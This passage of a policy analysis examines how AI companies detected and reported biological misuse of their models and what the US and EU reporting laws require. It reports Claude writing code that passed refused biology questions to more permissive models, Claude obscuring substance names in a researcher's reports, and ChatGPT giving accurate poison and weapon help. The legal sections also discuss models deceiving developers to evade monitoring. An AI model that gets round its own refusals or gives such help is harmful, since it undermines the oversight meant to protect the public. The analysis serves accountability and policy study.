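Two biosecurity specialists reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told the New York Times that its cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases provided real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI to build harmful pathogens. She warned that seemingly legitimate research could let such people "hide in plain sight".

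Both went further than Anthropic, which had found state support for several of the projects but did not claim that any of them belonged to a weapons programme. Weber may have been drawing on what he knows about the countries involved. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and argued that only trusted researchers should have access to AI models this capable. But Anthropic did not name the countries in its biology cases, so readers can't connect Weber's claim about those three countries to any of the five cases.

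Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interpreted the same evidence much more cautiously. He told Gounder that all the research concerned pathogens that already threaten public health in different parts of the world, so studying them is "not suspicious on its own". This argument fits the three virus cases better than the two on venoms and toxins. Koblentz also said that the US military funds infectious disease research to protect its own troops. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institution's other links, and independent evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether a project was part of one. He did not think the published cases established any connection.

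The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give concealment. In *Anthropic Park*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology research, repeatedly asks why these people were hiding. He notes that virologists put their names on their papers and grant proposals, and thinks AI companies should ban any user who will not do the same. He sees the attempts to return after the bans as evidence of a hidden agenda. He thinks the only reason to do the chikungunya research now is to threaten or cause harm, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

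A false location is weak evidence of bad intent, because Claude isn't available where these scientists work, and any of them who wanted to use it had to conceal their location, whatever they were studying. Another specialist in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States or Europe. Anthropic's 30-day review supports this reading. If most of the research linked to adversarial institutions was ordinary, then ordinary scientists there are probably using Claude too.

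A platform that passes refused questions to another model is only slightly more suspicious. Biologists in countries with full access also complain about unnecessary refusals, and many would probably welcome a tool that avoided them.

The regional ban on Claude does not explain why the toxin researcher kept the names of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein out of progress reports to a national programme. The researcher might have been protecting unpublished results or following a confidentiality rule, but might also have been hiding the nature of the work. The compliance assessments in the venom case also matter, because they come from outside Anthropic and concern the same class of toxins. These details justify further investigation by someone who knows the institutions, but they fall well short of showing that anyone was making a weapon.

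Anthropic's conclusion is closer to Koblentz's than to Weber's. It presents the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are pursuing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its controls, not as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat close. That is a reasonable summary, provided that "state actors of concern" is not taken to cast suspicion on every scientist at a public institution in those countries.

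In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that people should "neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them". He praised Anthropic's transparency and was encouraged that the company had detected and disrupted the activity in every case. His assessment of the company's response is too generous, given how quickly the platform's operator returned.

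### What outsiders can and can't check

Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions, specific agents or techniques, partly to protect the scientists and partly because, Volz reports, it was unsure of their aims.

Anthropic withheld only some details, naming chikungunya and describing the other viruses by type. Still, it was much more guarded about biology than about other misuse. Elsewhere in the document, it attributes a procurement operation to a Moscow design bureau's staff, accuses Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities, and lists the web domains behind a network of fake dating apps. Security teams can look up those domains to check part of Anthropic's account, but the biology cases include no comparable details.

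The difference is defensible because a scientist wrongly linked to biological weapons could lose their career or face worse, and a published research plan could help an attacker. But anonymity protects individuals better than it protects groups. Readers know that Claude is unavailable in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so they can easily come to suspect virologists there in general. Anthropic partly answers the complaint that it presents working scientists as a threat by stating that it does not allege harmful intent. The statement would help more if the company also explained what would have cleared each project.

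The National quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. The user is right that the public can't verify the biology cases. Without a country, institution or submission date, outsiders can't look for the grant applications or ask the applicants for their side. Weber and Monarez read the report, but Volz does not say that they examined the underlying conversations. The AI companies and authorities that received the chikungunya findings are better placed to check them, although none has a duty to tell the public what it found.

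Anthropic also had reasons to want attention. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. According to The National, AI companies are also accused of stirring up panic to show how powerful their models are. A report that portrays a company as vigilant and its product as valuable to foreign scientists could serve all of these interests.

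Anthropic's account includes several details that a company wanting only to look good would probably have left out. Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped build the platform that worked around Claude's own refusals. It also rated the help in the bird flu case as limited, which does little to advertise the model's power. These admissions make the account more credible, though not independent. They also support Anthropic's case for vetting users and keeping records, which it was already introducing.

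Anthropic's report does not directly address the complaint about verification. The company says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services and hopes the examples will start a discussion with governments and other companies. It could have made the report easier to assess without naming anyone, for example by giving the number of accounts in each case or the number of worrying projects among the 35. An independent reviewer with access to the conversations could also say whether the summaries were fair.

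The evidence is also limited because much of it consists of what users told Claude. Scientists write grant applications to win money, and they may promise more than they can deliver. OpenAI deals with a similar problem in its threat reports. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes Russian operators who asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for despite not having been involved. Anthropic inferred from later research outputs that the chikungunya research had moved beyond a proposal. Those outputs are better evidence than the application, but they still came from the same users.

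### OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024, but its 2026 reports have concentrated on non-biological misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has case studies on romance scams, fake law firms, the targeting of people in the United States and covert influence operations, but none on biology. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and a report of 8 October, which CNA covered, was about influence operations from Russia and Iran. The August and September posts on OpenAI's *Security* page deal mainly with cybersecurity and an attempt to copy its models, and none has a title about biological misuse.

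OpenAI had cases it could have described in its February report. According to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal's July investigation, hundreds of users had asked about poisons or biological weapons, starting months before the report came out. Some received step-by-step guides that employees said even high school biology students could follow.

One likely reason companies publish less about biological misuse is that threat reports suit influence operations better. Propaganda has to appear in public to have an effect, so investigators can compare what a user typed with posts on social media. OpenAI did this in February for a campaign linked to Chinese law enforcement, and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. It also used a published scale to rate the impact of the Russian operation in its October report. Biological research may leave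 no public trace for years, and a detailed description could itself be dangerous. Publishing less about biology is therefore reasonable, but Anthropic has shown that a company can describe such cases in general terms.

The two companies' cases also involve different people. Anthropic wrote about five research efforts by trained scientists, most of whom appeared to have institutions behind them. It did not include a case of an untrained person asking for a known weapon, although its classifiers exist largely to stop such requests. The Journal's account of OpenAI mainly concerns ordinary users, and the public learned about them from journalists. In these reports, neither company has published how many people without scientific training ask for such help or how often they get it. Those figures would bear directly on whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

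Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence that its platform might have been misused to develop biological weapons. This implies that Anthropic's own threat reports from March, August and November 2025 contained no such evidence. OpenAI's 2026 reports are consistent with the claim. But the claim covers every private company, including DNA suppliers and other technology firms, which makes it much harder to establish, so the qualifier "to our knowledge" is appropriate. Google, for instance, also publishes on threats to its models, including a 2026 tracker, cited by Anthropic, of attempts to copy them.

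In a post quoted by Gounder, Tom Inglesby, head of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for detecting this activity and making it public, but added that "those efforts were voluntary". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a similar complaint, and Common Dreams quoted him as saying that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction by choice. Disclosure is also voluntary. Anthropic could leave biology out of its next report, and OpenAI has so far been free to leave it out of every report it published in 2026.

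OpenAI plans to publish a new Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The company announced the plan alongside tighter limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks. Regular updates would make it easier to compare periods if OpenAI counted the same things each time. It is not yet clear whether those counts will include biological misuse.

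## When do companies tell the authorities about a user?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both banned users over biology, and each decided for itself whether to alert the authorities. Only Anthropic has said that it did, informing governments about the platform in its chikungunya case. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI banned the people who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons but reported none of them. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026.

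### What the Journal reported

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that drew on current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons, and it described several of the exchanges. In one, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a user received detailed instructions for making a poison and said something about killing their parents. Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how the requests came to light, but strongly implied that they came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, not planned tests.

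The most serious claims come from unnamed sources, who told the Journal that experts in biology and terrorism had later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* says unnamed sources also told the newspaper that OpenAI had not notified law enforcement. According to The Decoder, executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is reasonable, given how often biologists complain about refusals, but a company whose models refuse less often has to rely more on what it does after a dangerous answer gets through.

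OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. This makes a catastrophe less likely, since a poison doesn't spread from person to person. It also weakens the case for not reporting the users, because a poisoning takes far less skill than an attack with a virus and is an ordinary crime that local police know how to investigate. The company said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also said its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI's only statement about reporting users was that it contacts law enforcement when it considers a danger credible, which doesn't explain why it judged that none of these users met that standard.

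Users sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People familiar with those exchanges did not know whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots would say. According to IBTimes UK's headline, the other chatbots answered too, but neither its article nor Mediafax's gives an example of a dangerous answer from any of the three. The Journal's evidence is therefore much stronger about OpenAI than about its competitors.

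### OpenAI's "imminent and credible" rule

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) explains how a conversation can reach the police. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff read the conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more thorough investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

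The threshold for banning a user is much lower than the threshold for telling the authorities. OpenAI's policies prohibit weapons development, so it can ban somebody for asking how to make a weapon without deciding whether they would ever use one. Suppose a user asks three questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, mentions no victim and never returns. OpenAI could ban the account immediately, but the conversation would contain little evidence that the person was serious, had access to a laboratory or planned to act soon. Under such a rule, a ban normally doesn't lead to a referral. OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

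The requirement that a risk be imminent suits shootings better than biological attacks. Someone who already owns a gun could act on the day of the conversation, but someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need months to obtain materials and learn the laboratory work. That person might pose no imminent risk while asking ChatGPT for help, and might have stopped asking by the time an attack was close. The rule is therefore least likely to produce a referral early on, when the authorities would have the most time to intervene.

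In June 2025, OpenAI published an "egregious cases" standard for biology that doesn't require an imminent attack, but the company did not define "egregious" or promise to report such cases. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes a third version of OpenAI's reporting standard, which refers to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". When the Journal asked about biological weapons and poisons, the company gave its general rule on imminent and credible risk. It is unclear whether the biology standard still has any separate effect.

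Of the reported cases, the one involving a user who mentioned killing their parents is the hardest to reconcile with the rule. If Mediafax's account is accurate, the conversation included possible victims and a method. OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the remark as a joke, perhaps because of something else in the conversation, but it has not said so publicly.

OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man in Florida to the FBI, according to Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*. He had written detailed plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and said he would kill her by the end of the month. The FBI gave two months of his conversations to the local sheriff's office in May 2026, and police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and the court sentenced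 him to eight years of probation. His messages included a specific victim and a deadline, details that people asking about pathogens may never give.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known case of a banned user whom OpenAI did not report did not involve biology. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old whose messages included disturbing descriptions of violence, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Staff reviewed and banned the account. They considered telling the police but found no "credible and imminent" plan. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

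Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and afterwards said he was disappointed with the company (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter explaining the decision and promising changes. She wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible in the preceding months, with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. She said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

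OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to detect banned users who return. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. It promised to improve that system, review the thresholds at which its automated tools flag violence, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. The second account, like the operator's return in Anthropic's chikungunya case, is a reason not to rely on bans alone, since a company may lose sight of the person it bans.

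An earlier report might have prevented the shooting, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the press accounts show what the police would have done with the information in June 2025. OpenAI has also not published how many users it banned for similar messages who never hurt anyone. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the attacker's account stood out at the time.

The looser criteria may help less with biology than with shootings. They help when a person seems violent but leaves out the details of a plan. Many worrying biology users ask for technical details but show no sign of violence. Mediafax dates the alarming ChatGPT exchanges to early 2026, when the looser criteria were probably already in use, although Pearl and CybersecAsia place the surge in requests in the summer of 2025. OpenAI has said it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account. The published accounts of its reply to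 the Journal include no such statement about any of the biology users.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

IBTimes UK says all four companies received dangerous requests but gives only OpenAI's rule for referring users to the authorities. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic contacted authorities about a research platform without alleging that anyone intended harm, which suggests that it doesn't always wait for an imminent attack. That report may have been easier to justify because the platform had many users, some with military links. However, one case doesn't show a general threshold, and Anthropic did not say that it had reported the researchers in the other four cases.

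### What US law allows and requires

No federal law required OpenAI to report the users in the Journal's investigation. The main federal statute on disclosing users' messages, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that offer communication or data storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. One exception allows a provider to give communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to wait for a warrant or a police request, and it may choose not to disclose anything.

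Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage, so lawyers can dispute how far it covers a conversation with a chatbot. If the Act does not apply, an AI company has more freedom to disclose, but it still has no duty to do so.

OpenAI's rule resembles the emergency exception. This may be partly due to legal caution, though the company does not say so in its April post. A company that reports an imminent threat to someone's life is fairly safe legally. To report a vague question about a pathogen, it would have to argue that the question amounted to an emergency or rely on another exception, such as the user's consent. The Act also lets a provider give the police material that appears to concern a crime, but only if the provider obtained it inadvertently, a condition that does not easily fit a conversation found by a system built to look for it.

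By contrast, federal law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to law enforcement. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can face a fine. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

This is a useful precedent for a reporting duty, but it would be hard to copy for biology. Possessing an abuse image is generally a crime in itself, so a company can report the image without predicting what the user will do next. Asking how a virus spreads is usually legal, and a duty to report every suspicious biology question would produce the many false alarms described earlier. A narrower duty would have to depend on more than the subject of the question.

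### What other countries require

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely crimes as well as those under way, and it doesn't require the danger to be imminent. Someone who asked for a poison and talked about killing their parents might therefore meet this standard more easily than OpenAI's. However, a hosting service is one that stores information for its users at their request, and it is debatable whether a chatbot fits that definition. A dual-use question alone would also rarely give the company grounds to suspect a crime.

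In the United Kingdom, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold information that a person knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism, unless they have a reasonable excuse. This duty applies to people in general, not only technology companies. But British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological purpose, so the duty would not cover information about a person planning to poison a relative for private reasons. It would also be difficult to enforce against a reviewer in California.

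Canada's federal privacy law allowed but did not require OpenAI to disclose information without a user's consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Solomon and his colleagues obtained voluntary commitments. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed to meet British Columbia's premier. Geist argued in response to the shooting that governments should seek more transparency from AI companies instead of requiring them to report users to the police.

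### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Its 30 October post announcing the figure gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and no baseline, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The number could reflect looser criteria, more users or better detection, and it is impossible to tell whether any of the referrals concerned biology.

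In the same post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond more cautiously to users whose recent conversations showed signs of violence. The company is also working on ways to end conversations in which someone fixates on harming others. These measures could help with a user who talks openly about killing, but they would do less about one who asks technical questions about a pathogen in a neutral tone.

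The referral rule also came up at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in July 2024. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that experts on the company's legal team make the difficult decisions and that the process had improved since Tumbler Ridge, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. The inquiry also considered a list of more than 30 cases, with over 70 deaths, in which attackers had allegedly used AI models. The list does not show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

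Fishman said it was unsurprising that so many cases involved ChatGPT, because it is the most widely used chatbot. Popularity may explain the number of cases, but it doesn't explain the share of requests that ChatGPT refuses. In a finding presented to the inquiry, Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation, reported that ChatGPT had refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. Head Topics also reports that all 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack plans, but Bot Mutiny did not find that detail in OpenAI's post.

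CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have urged Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Screening could stop a dangerous purchase even when no AI company has reported the buyer. It would do little about the poison requests that made up most of OpenAI's cases, since many poisons can be made without synthetic DNA.

OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report may provide more detail on referrals. The first edition will include data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, but it will cover only the second half of 2026. Most of the conduct the Journal described on 25 July predates that period.

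## What must developers disclose under laws already passed?

Frontier developers also have duties under newer laws written specifically for AI. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Union has been able to enforce its own since August 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require developers to document how they handle dangerous capabilities and to report certain incidents to a government body. Developers must report biological misuse only if it meets the law's definition of an incident, which depends mostly on whether anyone has been harmed.

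### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

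California's law covers biology under the broader category of catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biological harm to count, the model must contribute by giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. The threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, the law's definition excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. That exclusion may cover much of what a beginner asks about known poisons.

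A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It doesn't have to publish anything about what its users have done.

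The duty to report covers only a "critical safety incident", which means any of these four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

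Only the item on deceptive models can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers models that deceive their developers, not users who misuse models. Biological misuse would normally qualify only as harm from a catastrophic risk.

The Act does not make entirely clear how much harm must occur for a catastrophic risk to materialise. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the most natural reading is that the risk materialises only when an event causes that much harm. The state could argue that a failed attack that injured three people also counts, because it could have injured many more, and courts must interpret the Act liberally to serve its purposes. Under either reading, some harm must already have happened.

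A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which could include the spread of an engineered virus that had already made people ill. The rule would therefore not require a developer to warn the police about a user who told a chatbot of an attack planned for the next day.

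### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word as California does. It also has the same rule on imminent danger, including its limitation.

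New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, count this requirement among the provisions that depart markedly from California's law. The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

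Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the codified text on the New York State Senate's site, will also let members of the public report a critical safety incident. That could help if a victim or doctor learned of an incident before the developer did, but the incident would still have to meet the same definition.

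Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits. They will also have to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

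Because the three states share a definition of what must be reported, a developer can use one internal procedure for all of them, built around the shortest deadline. But misuse that California's law doesn't cover won't become reportable in New York or Illinois in 2027 either.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the European rules can cover weaker models. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

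The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company can choose another way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

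The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes biological risk more broadly than the state laws do. It covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". It sets no minimum number of casualties, and the model's assistance doesn't have to be expert-level. A company must assess this risk and explain in a Model Report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

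The incident rule is narrower than the risk description. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The words "or indirectly" matter for biology because a model doesn't release a pathogen itself. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes this definition but expressly excludes the incident-reporting duty on general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle how close the link between a chatbot's answer and a later death must be.

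Companies that signed the Code must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. They must also report if they suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that companies must look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers. This is useful in biology because a company may not learn from its own records that a user went on to hurt someone. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Companies must describe the model's relevant outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

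| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
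| Biological risk | Expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Enabling an attack or accident, including by making one much easier; no casualty minimum |
| What the company must publish | Framework, and risk summaries with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form | Summaries of its framework and Model Reports, where necessary |
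| Reportable incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury from misuse of weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer | Same | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and certain other harms |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an incident that poses imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for an incident that poses imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for an incident that poses imminent danger | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
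| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2029 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

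In all three states, only large developers face penalties for failing to report. A $1 million penalty is trivial for OpenAI, which has tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances. The maximum European penalty is large enough to matter financially.

### Did Anthropic have to report its five cases?

California's law was the only state law in force when Anthropic found the five cases. It applied to Anthropic as a large frontier developer, but may not have covered every model involved. Claude Opus 5, which drafted the orthopoxvirus application, very probably exceeded the law's computing threshold. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models that may not have exceeded it. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the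 threshold.

The cases must also fit one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and Anthropic did not lose control of a model. The company described grant applications, data analysis and designs for toxins, but no death, injury or property damage. Without harm, it doesn't matter whether Claude's help was expert-level or the research could have led to a weapon.

The remaining category is deception, which the law covers only when a model deceives its developer. The users hid their locations from Anthropic, and the operator of the chikungunya platform returned under new identities, but these were deceptions by customers. The platform comes closest to qualifying because Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. However, Claude was helping the operator get around Claude's own refusals, and Anthropic did not report that the model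 tried to deceive the company. In the toxin case, Claude followed the researcher's instructions to describe two substances vaguely in reports, but the readers of those reports worked for a national research programme, not for Anthropic.

On the published facts, Anthropic had no duty to report any of the five cases to California, because none was a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule didn't apply for the same reason. When Anthropic told government authorities about the chikungunya platform, it did more than SB 53 required.

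The result would be the same even if the research had gone much further. If one of the laboratories had used Claude to make a virus more transmissible and then stored it in a freezer, a government would want to know about that danger. But the event would not be a critical safety incident under California, New York or Illinois law until the virus hurt someone or caused damage.

European law leads to a similar answer. The five projects caused no death or other listed harm, so they were not serious incidents. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including Sonnet 4, into line with the Act.

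### Did OpenAI have to report the ChatGPT users?

OpenAI is also a large frontier developer. Press accounts give conflicting dates for the exchanges, so some may have taken place before SB 53 applied. The accounts also don't identify the model behind each answer, so some exchanges may not have involved a frontier model as the law defines it.

The ChatGPT answers are harder to classify than a blocked request because the safeguards failed and some users reportedly received accurate help. But California's definition of a critical safety incident depends on whether harm resulted, not on whether the model answered, and the accounts of the Journal's investigation include no case of these users going on to hurt someone. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the answers under that definition.

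The case of the user who reportedly mentioned killing their parents shows how limited the definition is. If that person had used ChatGPT's instructions to fatally poison both parents, the two deaths would have been far below the level at which a risk counts as catastrophic. On the most natural reading, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report to California. The company could also have argued that similar instructions were already publicly available. The user's apparent intent would not have triggered the 24-hour rule either.

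In Europe, by contrast, a single death can be a serious incident, so OpenAI would have had to report a fatal poisoning within ten days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that its model had contributed to the death. Without an injury, the accurate answer was not a serious incident there either.

### How far the law depends on actual harm

The two episodes fit the hypothesis that misuse without injury falls outside the incident definitions. A few invented events show how far this goes.

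| Invented event | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A user receives an accurate recipe for a weapon and does nothing with it | No report | No incident report; possibly a near miss |
| Police arrest a user the day before a planned attack | No report | No incident report; a near miss |
| A user poisons and kills one relative with a model's help | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
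| An engineered agent seriously injures 60 people, with expert-level help from a model | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring while working on a pathogen, and nobody is hurt | Report, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No incident report; possibly a near miss |

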